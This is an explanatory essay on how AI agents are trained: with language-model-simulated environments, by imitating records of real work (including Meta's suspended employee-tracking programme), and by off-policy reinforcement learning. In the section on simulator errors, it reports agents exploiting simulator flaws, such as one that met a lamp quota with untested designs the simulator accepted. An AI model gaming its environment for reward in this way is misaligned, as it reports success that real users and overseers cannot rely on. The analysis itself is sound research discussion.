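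Since the result is ordinary code, a lab can reset it and run many copies cheaply. But these environments are much simpler than a faithful Slack clone. They are mostly databases behind text-based tools, without the visual interface that a computer-use agent has to learn. The test agent has no access to the real business, so it can only check the code against a description that a model helped to write. Suppose the description says a shop refuses every refund after 30 days, but staff at the real shop make exceptions for regular customers. All the tests would pass, and an agent trained in the environment would learn the wrong policy.

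### How DreamGym works

Agents can also be trained without the application's code. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamGym, a system developed largely at Meta that replaces the environment with a language model.

The "experience model", a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learns from records of real interactions. Each step in a record contains a state, an action and the state that followed, and a stronger model adds an explanation of why the action had that result. The experience model learns to produce both the explanation and the next state. States are short lists of buttons, links and content, which are much easier to predict than a web page's raw code.

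During a rollout, the agent chooses an action and the experience model writes what happens next. In one published example, the agent has to find the message attached to the first code change of April 2023. When it clicks on a count of all changes, the experience model reasons that this is a sensible step and writes a page listing changes by date. The agent opens the first entry and finds the message "Add API migration notes". The experience model made up both the page and the answer, so no such change needs to exist. It also decides whether the agent succeeded, giving 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise.

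To keep these inventions plausible, DreamGym gives the experience model the task, the history of the attempt, and similar steps retrieved from a replay buffer. The buffer starts with real records, and DreamGym adds synthetic ones as the agent improves. Without the history, the simulated pages drifted off topic and contradicted earlier ones.

The experience model also writes new tasks by varying those that are most informative for the current agent. Chen and colleagues measure this by the variance of the rewards in a group of n attempts:

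value = (1/n) × Σ (reward − mean reward)²

For pass/fail rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of successful attempts. Two successes in eight attempts give 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Four successes give the maximum of 0.25, and all successes or all failures give 0. The method generates harder variations of tasks near the maximum and caps the share of generated tasks to keep the original ones in the mix. It then updates the agent's weights with a standard algorithm such as GRPO.

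### What DreamGym achieved

Chen and colleagues trained three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and tested them on the original benchmarks. The table shows average success rates across the three models after training with GRPO. A transition is one action and its result.

| Benchmark | RL on 80,000 real transitions | DreamGym alone | DreamGym, then RL on 5,000 real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
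| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena-Lite (several kinds of website) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Training on simulated experience worked about as well as training on real experience on WebShop, but worse on ALFWorld, where the Qwen model scored 71.0% against 79.8%. Adding 5,000 real transitions, a sixteenth of the number in the first column, raised the WebShop average by almost nine points and put the ALFWorld average slightly ahead of ordinary training. This is the most useful result for a lab, because it suggests that simulated practice can prepare a model to learn more from a small amount of real experience, which is harder to collect.

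The comparison on WebArena, where DreamGym appears to do best, is weak. The test has only 165 tasks, so the averages correspond to about 19 successes for DreamGym and 11 for ordinary training. The ordinary training was also poorly supported, because Chen and colleagues could run only four WebArena servers at once, had to reset them by hand, and kept attempts that the benchmark had graded wrongly. Their text mentions success rates above 30%, but only the relative improvement exceeds 30%, and agents trained purely in DreamGym had success rates of 9.1% to 14.5%.

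DreamGym also used real data that the "0" in the paper's results table doesn't include. That figure covers only the agent's training. The experience model was trained on 3,600 recorded attempts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps per attempt, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps for each benchmark. Much of this data already existed, including successful runs by the best agents on WebArena's public leaderboard, and the WebShop success rate was already above 50% with only 10,000 recorded steps. But all these records had to be collected in a working environment first.

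The "real" environments in these experiments are also simulations. WebShop is a replica of a shop, ALFWorld is a set of virtual homes, and WebArena is a set of websites that researchers host. The experiments show that a language model can partly replace a hand-built simulator, which matters for cost, but they don't measure how the agent performs in a real shop.

### A guarantee that needs a very accurate simulator

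Chen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much an agent improves in the original environment after an update in the simulated one:

real improvement ≥ simulated gain − penalty for a large policy change − 2 × [ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γ × R_max × ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest error in any reward, and ε_P is its largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0.9, an agent effectively looks about ten steps ahead.

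Suppose the rewards are perfect, R_max is 1, and the simulator's predictions are off by at most 1%. The last term is then 2 × (2 × 0.9 × 0.01/0.01) = 3.6. An attempt in these experiments earns at most 1 in total, so the penalty would exceed any realistic gain. The penalty would fall below 0.1 only if the error stayed under about 0.03% in every possible situation, including those the agent never encounters. Longer tasks make this worse, because the term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ).

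The paper asserts that both errors, ε_R and ε_P, can be very small in practice, but it estimates neither. The closest it comes is having GPT-4o score 100 sampled attempts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as consistency and hallucination. The benchmark results are much better evidence for DreamGym than the bound is.

### Simia

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses general-purpose models as simulators without first training them on a particular environment. Its simplest method, Simia-SFT, produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model receives a real example, the available tools and the rules, and writes a complete new attempt, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. A program then repairs formatting errors and discards attempts that call nonexistent tools.

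Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 examples into 90,000 in this way and tested the trained models on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved from 36.9% to 58.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 54.2% but behind o4-mini at 63.2%. A smaller Qwen model reached 49.3%, compared with 35.7% when it trained only on the original examples. The extra data clearly helped, but GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote it. Both do better on the benchmark than any of the trained models, so some of the gain probably came from imitating stronger agents.

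Simia-RL is a closer test of simulated practice because the model being trained chooses its own actions. OpenAI's o4-mini supplies the tools' replies and judges whether each attempt succeeded. This training raised the smaller model's score on τ²-Bench by only 1.7 points, from 49.3%.

On OfficeBench, which tests work across several office applications, agents trained in a simulated environment did better than agents trained in the benchmark's own environment, scoring 64.7% against 60.8% on tasks with two applications and 34.5% against 28.6% on tasks with three. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. If an agent books a meeting at a bad time, OfficeBench returns a short, fixed error message, whereas o4-mini might explain that the meeting overlaps with lunch. A less faithful environment can therefore train agents better, but the agent is getting help from a stronger model, which real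 office software won't provide.

### Simulators trained on millions of records

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a much larger effort. Its simulators learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven areas, including terminals, search, Android and desktop software. The team reports that an agent trained in simulation can do better than one trained only in real environments.

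It attributes much of this advantage to the control that developers have over the simulator. They can tell it to return incomplete search results, so that the agent has to look further, or to make a software installation fail because the disk is full. Ordinary environments may produce such problems too rarely for an agent to learn from them. For this reason, the team presents simulation as an addition to real environments and says the point is not to save money.

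The data requirements support that view. The main source of scalable data was a fleet of containers, phones and desktops on which agents carried out generated tasks. A lab therefore needs many working environments before it can train a simulator like this one. The team also wants the simulator to cover proprietary systems and irreversible operations, where practice is impossible, but those areas probably have the fewest records to learn from.

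### Dreaming about last week's work

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel proposes a "/dream" command that would train a model in simulations tailored to one user. Today's coding tools have a command that uses a little compute to summarise a long session. Dreaming would use a huge amount to build environments that resemble the user's work, practise in them and update the model's weights. After a week with a company's accounts, the model might practise on thousands of invented invoices and month-end closings. Patel thinks this could become a fourth way to turn compute into ability, after pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He is encouraged by EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games partly by playing them in its own simulation, but calls dreaming much more speculative because the world is harder to simulate than a game.

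The closest existing attempt simulated part of a lamp-making project in Cairo. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers over chat for five shifts, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it made two. They then turned the transcripts into a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another copy of the model played the workers, the shops and the city. They used the simulation to evaluate agents, not to train them, but their account of building it shows what a model that simulates a training environment would have to get right.

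### Errors an agent can learn from

Agents that practise in inaccurate environments learn wrong habits, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that hallucinated environments corrupt the rewards on which agents train. DreamGym and Simia address this objection by testing their agents outside the simulator, where the agents usually improve. DreamGym also ends training with practice in the real environment, where the agent can unlearn mistakes. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a way to correct the predictions themselves, by rewarding a model when its predicted next state is close in meaning to what the environment returned.

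Training makes the problem harder because it pushes the agent towards whatever earns a high score, including actions that succeed more often in the simulator than they would in reality. In an early version of Memphis, an agent met its target of five lamps by taping light strips inside cardboard tubes. It had never tested the design, yet the simulated lamps worked every time. If this had been a training run, the update would have reinforced building untested lamps. The world model also made the simulated workers too reliable, so Ahmed and Khalil used a separate program to introduce worker mistakes at random, at roughly the rates they had counted in Cairo.

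Their bound helps explain why a simulator can work for one agent and fail for another. The difference between an agent's real and simulated scores is at most the maximum score times the sum of the simulator's average errors at each step, with each average weighted by how often that agent would reach each situation in reality. Ten steps with an average error of 1% can shift the result by at most 10% of the maximum. This is far more forgiving than DreamGym's worst-case bound, but it applies to a fixed agent, and training may lead the agent into situations where the errors are larger. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this "hallucination drift" and describes it as a recurring failure.

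The DreamGym and Simia results only partly answer this objection. Their agents did not exploit the simulators badly enough to cancel the gains, but the agents were small models, and Simia's reinforcement learning lasted just 64 steps. Cursor's experience suggests that stronger models look harder for shortcuts. A better test would be to train a strong agent for much longer and track both its score in the simulator and its real success. If the score kept rising while real success stalled or fell, the agent would be learning the simulator's flaws.

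### Facts that were never in the session

However much a model practices in an environment it imagines, it cannot learn facts that nobody recorded, such as how reliable particular technicians are. In Cairo, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 27% and 85%. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that narrowing this to within ten percentage points would take about 65 cases, or 13 projects like theirs.

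Memphis handles unknown facts by drawing a different plausible value for each simulated city, much as roboticists vary the physics in their simulators. An agent trained this way might usefully learn to plan for delays or ask more questions, but it still wouldn't know which shop had lamp stands in stock. Such knowledge mattered in the simulation, where a one-page note on where to buy parts and who could wire them, with some advice on past mistakes, raised Sol's average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2. The difference is large, though each average comes from only five trials and the note was written with Sol's errors in mind.

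DreamGym and Simia do not test this objection, because their simulators start with examples from the same benchmark or a closely related one. These examples range from 76 office tasks in one Simia experiment to thousands of recorded attempts for DreamGym, whereas a single user's session might cover only a few tasks. Dreaming therefore looks most practical when the session leaves behind something the model can run. A coding agent could copy a company's repository, delete features and practise rebuilding them, using the company's tests to check its work. The code would behave as it does at work, so the model would only have to invent the assignments.

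## Learning by imitating records of real work

Most office work leaves records that a model can learn from, but nothing that it could run. An accountant who closes a company's books every month, for example, leaves clicks, messages, spreadsheets and corrections. A lab that trains a model to reproduce these records doesn't need to copy the accounting software. It doesn't need a grader either, because the accountant's own action serves as the right answer, and the model doesn't touch real accounts during training. The records also contain facts that a simulator couldn't invent, such as which supplier always sends its invoice twice.

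Records can be cheap as well. Spirit Airlines left about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages when it ceased operations in May 2026, and Google proposed to buy its internal data for $10 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. That is less than two cents a message, so the price of one $1,000 task in a simulated environment would buy about 60,000 messages. This comparison overstates the archive's value, because one piece of work may be spread over hundreds of messages, and somebody has to remove the personal information first. Even so, the newsletter post *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* reports that micro1, the vendor that plans to spend $1 billion on company records, later bid $12.5 million.

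### What each kind of record leaves out

Researchers call a step-by-step record of a real task a trace. The fullest kind is a screen recording with clicks and keystrokes, but even this omits whatever happened away from the screen. If an accountant changes the date on an invoice from 31 March to 1 April, she may be correcting a typing error, following a rule about when goods count as delivered, or acting on a phone call from the customer. The recording looks the same in all three cases, and a model that learns from it may start changing dates when there is no reason to.

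Code histories give more of the reasons for what people did. They pair each change to a program with a short message, and sometimes with the bug report and a reviewer's comments. But they leave out most of the work that led to the change. A fix that took two days of reading logs and testing wrong guesses can appear as four changed lines.

Finished files record even less of how the work was done. In January 2026, OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, with the confidential parts removed (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Such files could help a task builder write realistic assignments or rubrics, but a model can't learn from a slide deck which steps produced it.

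Logs of deployed agents need the least conversion, since they already hold every command and its result in the format a model uses. However, the actions come from an older model and include its mistakes, and the log may not show whether the user was happy with the outcome. A lab that wants to train a model on these logs needs a way to score them, which the next section covers.

The missing reasons are hard to fill in afterwards. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Ohio State University had a model write a justification for each recorded expert action, then trained an agent on both the actions and the justifications. The agent's success rate fell from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop, the replica shop that DreamGym also used, and from 80.5% to 74.2% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The researchers attribute the drop to the model writing its justifications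 without seeing what other actions would have led to, which means it may have made up some of the facts in them.

### Recovering clicks from video

The internet holds millions of screen-recorded tutorials, but they don't include a log of what the presenter clicked or typed. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs these actions from the video. One part detects when an action occurs, and another infers details such as where the presenter clicked. The researchers then use the reconstructed traces for further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning of a computer-use agent.

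*Watch and Learn* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its "inverse dynamics model" infers which action led from one screen to the next. The researchers train it on recordings of computer use in which the actions are known, then apply it to tutorials. They use the results as training data and as worked examples in an agent's input during a task. The second use doesn't change the agent's weights.

Tutorials have an advantage over silent recordings because the presenter often explains why each step is necessary. But presenters usually rehearse and edit, so the videos probably contain few of the mistakes and recoveries common in ordinary work. Some actions are also ambiguous on screen. For example, pasting a paragraph looks much the same whether the presenter used a menu or a keyboard shortcut.

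### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta began collecting traces that included real clicks by installing software on its American employees' work computers, in a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Roytburg, citing Reuters, writes that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a designated list of work applications and websites. Meta said in its announcement that its models were good at research and coding but still struggled with basic computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help by doing their daily work. It promised to protect sensitive content and not to use the data for anything else, including performance reviews.

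Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's superintelligence team, had complained in 2024 that no pool of valuable agent data existed, so companies would have to produce it.

Mark Zuckerberg appears to have given a further reason in a leaked recording. According to eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs*, he argued that models learn by watching very smart people, so Meta's engineers make better examples than outside contractors. The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI* dates the recording to a staff meeting on 30 April.

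Employees immediately objected that the software might pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, especially since the list of approved applications included Gmail. Many also feared that they were training their replacements, and in the same week Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. When one employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a company laptop. Meta left its European staff out of the programme, which Platformer attributes to Europe's privacy law and worker protections. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* cites a legal scholar, Valerio De Stefano, who thought such tracking would probably violate EU data protection rules.

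One Meta employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the tracking software's log files and concluded that the software also captured code changes, clipboard activity and the websites people visited. Management disputed this without giving a detailed technical explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*.

In June, after more than 1,500 employees signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* adds that the software had been draining laptop batteries and using so much data that some people noticed it on their home internet connections.

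The programme stopped later that month because Meta had failed to secure the data it collected. Outlook Business reports that Meta discovered on 18 June that employees throughout the company could open the tracking data, and that a first patch didn't fix the problem. Meta paused the collection after an employee filed an internal security report. According to Quartz (2026), the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data, and one employee said it also contained tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had looked at the data improperly. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* attributes the exposure to a mistake in internal permissions, not an outside attacker.

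Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that by mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended, though not cancelled. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, written after 9 October, reports no restart.

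The episode suggests that Meta, one of the richest AI developers, considered its existing data on computer use inadequate. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the episode is not evidence that such data improves agents. It also weakens the idea that records of work are easy to obtain, since Meta owned the laptops and employed the people it recorded, yet suspended the collection within about two months. A later section covers consent and contracts.

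### How small mistakes grow

Once a lab has its traces, the usual way to learn from them is imitation learning, which raises the probability that the model assigns to each recorded action. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as

loss = −Σ log π(a | s)

where s is a recorded situation, a is the expert's action in it, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. If the model gives the expert's click a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3.

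A model trained this way can get nearly every step right and still fail at long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Raising that chance to 90% would require cutting the error rate to about one mistake in 1,900 steps.

That calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, which is too pessimistic when an agent can notice an error and go back. But the records it learns from contain few examples of this. An expert booking a flight rarely enters an impossible date, so the records rarely show the error page that follows. An agent that does enter one is in a situation its training didn't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

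Ross and Bagnell, two roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Take a task of T steps, and let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's action in a situation that the expert would have reached. In the worst case, every step from the first departure to the end goes wrong. A departure at the first step then costs T steps, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of failed steps is at most

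ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which Ross and Bagnell round up to the simpler bound T² × ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 failed steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples it.

Together with Gordon, they proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The researchers first train a policy on the expert's records and let it attempt the task. They then show the expert the situations the policy got into and ask what she would have done in each. For example, an accountant might see that the agent has posted a payment to the wrong customer and answer that the next step should be to reverse the entry. The researchers add these answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. After a few rounds, the data contains the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

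Under favourable assumptions, DAgger's bound grows only with T × ε, which is 0.1 failed steps in the same example, a hundredth of the earlier figure. One assumption is that a single mistake causes no more than about one extra failed step if the expert takes over afterwards. That is reasonable when the agent opens the wrong menu, but not when it deletes a database. Also, ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, which may be harder to keep at 0.001 than the error rate in the expert's more orderly situations.

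DAgger also loses much of the advantage of using existing records. Old records may not show what an expert would do in the situations the agent gets into, so the lab has to keep experts available, and the agent needs somewhere to make its mistakes. Labs can reduce the need for human experts by using a stronger model instead. The KAT-Coder recipe applies much the same idea, with specialist models guiding a student on the student's own rollouts.

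### Trying what the expert did not do

Zhang and colleagues developed a method called early experience, in which an agent learns from its own actions without more help from the expert. For each situation in the expert's records, the model proposes several actions other than the one the expert took. The researchers carry out each action in the environment and save what happens next. Nobody scores the results, but even an error message or an unchanged page contains useful information.

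"Agent Learning via Early Experience" tests two ways of using the results of actions the model tries itself. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the result of each action, then trains on the expert's records as usual. In self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own alternatives and explains why the expert's was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the action. In a shopping task with a $20 limit, for example, the explanation might be that the $30 red shirt is the right colour but over budget, while the $15 blue shirt meets both the style and price requirements. Unlike the justifications that made agents worse, these explanations draw on outcomes the model has seen.

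The researchers trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on each of eight benchmarks. The table gives averages across the three models.

| Benchmark | No training | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 16.1% | 78.9% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 3.1% | 53.4% | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0% | 17.8% | 25.2% | 32.0% |
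| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 6.2% | 21.3% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 10.4% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 36.6% |
| SearchQA (answering by search; F1 score) | 17.9 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.3% | 46.9% | 58.3% | 57.7% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 1.2% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 7.3% |

Plain imitation accounted for most of the improvement on nearly every benchmark, which supports training on records. Early experience then added up to 14 points. Its gains were largest in shopping and in travel planning, where an agent has to satisfy many constraints at once. On WebArena-Lite, it added only a few successes among 165 tasks.

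Imitation worked much less well when the researchers changed the conditions. They tested the BFCLv3 agents on tasks where a tool or a piece of information was missing, or where the context was very long. A Qwen model trained by imitation had succeeded in 26.7% of the ordinary tasks, but it succeeded in only 7.6% of these, hardly better than the 7.1% it managed with no training. World modelling raised the figure to 12.9%, but self-reflection only to 8.3%. On unfamiliar versions of the ALFWorld tasks, a Llama model scored 63.3% after imitation and 78.1% after world modelling. The agents trained with world modelling seem to have learned something about how the environment responds, which remained useful when the expert's exact steps no longer applied.

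Early experience also needed fewer records. On WebShop, it beat imitation of the full set of expert demonstrations while using only an eighth of them, and on ALFWorld it did so with half. This matters if recording people is expensive or unpopular. Early experience also kept its advantage over imitation on WebArena with a 70-billion-parameter model, though the researchers were able to adjust only a small part of the model's weights.

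On three benchmarks, the researchers then trained the agents with GRPO. Agents that had started with early experience ended with higher scores than those that had started with imitation alone. Agents with no supervised preparation did worst and trained unstably. For these small models, records were most useful as preparation for practice with rewards. DeepSeek's pipeline follows the same order, beginning reinforcement learning after a few thousand worked examples.

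The method still needs an environment, though it doesn't need a grader. To compare alternatives fairly, the researchers have to return to the same recorded situation and try something else, as they can in a benchmark. In a real company, trying alternatives could mean sending a customer the wrong contract. A lab with recordings of such work would therefore have to build a copy of the software or have a model predict what would have happened.

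### Can an imitator outdo the people it copies?

Zhang and colleagues argue that imitation limits an agent to what the people who made its training data thought to include. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, which enabled the Go program AlphaGo to play better than any human. But Go has clear rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could find out which unfamiliar moves worked. A model that only reproduces records has no such test and will have difficulty finding a method that isn't in those records.

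A model trained to imitate workers can still outperform each of them. Suppose five clerks each make the right choice 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 94% of the time, so a model that always takes the most common action can beat every one of them. This works only if the clerks face comparable decisions and don't share the same bad habits. If four of the five enter travel costs under the wrong heading, the model will do so too, and more consistently. A model can also combine the skills of different people, such as a tax lawyer and a programmer.

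In practice, models trained by imitation often perform worse than the people or models they imitate. In the Simia experiments, the models trained on attempts written by GPT-5 and o4-mini all scored below both of them. Compounding mistakes make it even harder to match an expert over a long task. If Zuckerberg did argue for recording engineers instead of contractors, that would make sense given this pattern, since better examples raise the level that a model can approach by imitation.

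A lab could improve the model's performance further by training it only on the best work, but records of clicks and keystrokes don't show which work is best. For example, half of a company's accountants may reconcile their accounts before closing the books and half afterwards. A model trained on all of their records will learn both habits, unless the training data also shows whose books had to be reopened.

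## Learning from rewards on data the model did not produce

Suppose the accountants' records do show whose books had to be reopened. Those who reconciled their accounts before closing had to reopen the books 5% of the time, and those who reconciled afterwards 20%. A model that imitates both habits equally often will have to reopen the books about 12.5% of the time, but one that learns from the outcomes can learn to reconcile before closing and get close to 5%.

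Offline reinforcement learning aims to train a model from rewards on data it did not produce. This is harder than it looks, because the data covers only the choices made by whoever produced it.

### Reweighting old attempts

Suppose an older version of a model asked the customer a question before 20% of refunds, and the current version would ask before 40%. The old data then contain half as many attempts with a question as the current version would produce. Importance weights correct for this by counting each old attempt with a question 0.4/0.2 = 2 times and each one without a question 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. The weighted average of the rewards estimates how well the current version would do, without running it.

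An attempt with many steps needs the product of the ratios at every step:

weight = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is the situation in which the model chose it. For a language model, every token is a step. If the new version gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old version did, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Two attempts that differ this little at each token would differ in weight by a factor of nearly 500 million, and the one with the higher weight would determine almost the whole update.

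Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, so they partly cancel. If they typically deviate from 1 by 1%, the average squared weight over 1,000 tokens is about 1.1, which is harmless. If they typically deviate by 10%, it is about 21,000, which by a common rule of thumb means that about 21,000 old attempts provide as much information as one fresh attempt. Exact correction is therefore easy for small differences between the two policies but practically impossible for moderate ones.

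### What the usual remedies cost

GRPO normally clips the ratios to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If the probability of a token in a successful attempt has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, its ratio is 1.3, and the update stops raising that probability. Clipping keeps the policy from changing too much in response to old data, but it discards some of that data. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined 90 million training tokens and found that the ratios furthest from 1 tended to belong to tokens where the model was least certain what to write. The model often has the most to learn from these tokens.

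GRPO also weights each token by its own ratio instead of the whole product. This keeps the weights small, but they don't reflect how likely the new policy is to reach that token. An agent that would no longer open a customer's file is still trained on what to type into it. According to Li and Liu, the resulting bias can grow with the square of the attempt's length, much as compounding errors do in imitation learning. They consider it tolerable when the policies differ only by a few updates to the model. It becomes dangerous when the policies also differ for other reasons, for example because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

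A single weight for the whole sequence has no such bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with length. Li and Liu favour capping the weight. With a cap of 2, the attempt that should count 21,000 times counts twice, so the estimate is biased towards the old policy's behaviour.

The crudest remedy is to discard data above a certain age. This wastes the compute used to generate it. The slowest attempts are also the most likely to be too old by the time they finish, so the model may get less practice at long tasks. Zheng and colleagues mention repository repairs that can take more than 100 minutes and over 80 rounds of interaction.

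### How stale the data can be

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the age of training data matters by storing each attempt and training on it once, after a fixed number of weight updates. With ordinary GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model learned more slowly and ended at a lower accuracy as the delay grew from 0 to 256 updates. When they removed the clipping, training with a 256-update delay at first went much better, sometimes as well as training on fresh data, but then collapsed.

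Clipping had evidently discarded useful information from the old attempts. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced it with M2PO, which limits the average squared logarithm of the ratios in a batch to 0.04, so that a typical ratio stays within about 20% of 1. To meet the limit, M2PO drops the tokens with the most extreme ratios. On the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, it discarded 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% under clipping. Across six model sizes, training with M2PO on data at least 256 updates old matched training on fresh data. The tests were mostly in mathematics, with one coding benchmark.

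Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) went further in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. In their method, μ-GRPO, the model generates a large set of attempts, trains on it for 1,024 updates, and then generates a new set. As before, loosening the clipping led to early gains and a later collapse, which they traced to failed attempts. After enough updates against such an attempt, the current model gives some token in it less than a ten-thousandth of its original probability, so the model would practically never write the text that follows. The per-token weights don't reflect this, so the model keeps training on that text. Removing the text after the improbable tokens prevented the collapse, but removing only the tokens themselves did not. μ-GRPO drops any failed attempt that contains such a token.

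The table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 4,096 updates' worth of training.

| Model | GRPO, new data every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
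| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

Tian and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores in all three columns and could hide a decline late in training. Still, μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the loss, and training took about a third less time on average. In a coding test, it scored 38.6%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary GRPO, and took less than half the time to train.

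One of their runs comes close to pure offline learning. The Qwen mathematics model trained for all 4,096 updates only on attempts by its original version. It reached 45.7%, 1.6 points below ordinary GRPO. Training on a fixed set of scored attempts can evidently nearly match ordinary GRPO, at least if the attempts are the model's own and a program can check the answers.

Other experiments had problems much sooner. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for three algorithms when the number of updates per set of attempts rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that the model's outputs lost variety faster as the data got older, which left it with fewer alternatives to compare. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some parts of the network, a small update can send a token through different parts and change its probability abruptly.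 *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that once such a model trained on the same batch for more than one update, it needed both clipping and a technique that reuses the recorded routes.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the limits differ so much. The researchers trained small Llama models on mathematics problems and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates before the model generating the attempts received the new weights. Whether training collapsed depended on the product of the two. The 3-billion-parameter model remained stable up to a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed from 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ upwards. A lab that doubles the interval between weight transfers therefore has to roughly halve the learning rate.

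Above the limit, a lower learning rate only postponed the collapse, from 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ to 320 at 10⁻⁷. The slower run would still have looked healthy after 200 updates. Song and colleagues mostly ran each setting once and could date a collapse only to the nearest transfer of weights, so the exact times are less certain than the pattern. The pattern implies that an age limit in updates means little without the learning rate. The limit also depends on the algorithm, since these runs used GRPO without the corrections that let Tian and colleagues go to 1,024.

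### Actions that nobody tried

Better weights can't help with actions missing from the data. If a company's staff always emailed customers about late payments, their probability of calling was zero, and no weighting of the records can show whether a phone call would have worked better.

A model can estimate the value of an untried action from similar cases, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose value is overestimated. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good, and the estimates of their value are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 0.15 too high on average. In a simulated environment, the agent would try that action, receive a lower reward than predicted and reduce its estimate. With a fixed set of records, nothing corrects the error, and the model may learn to prefer the actions with the least data.

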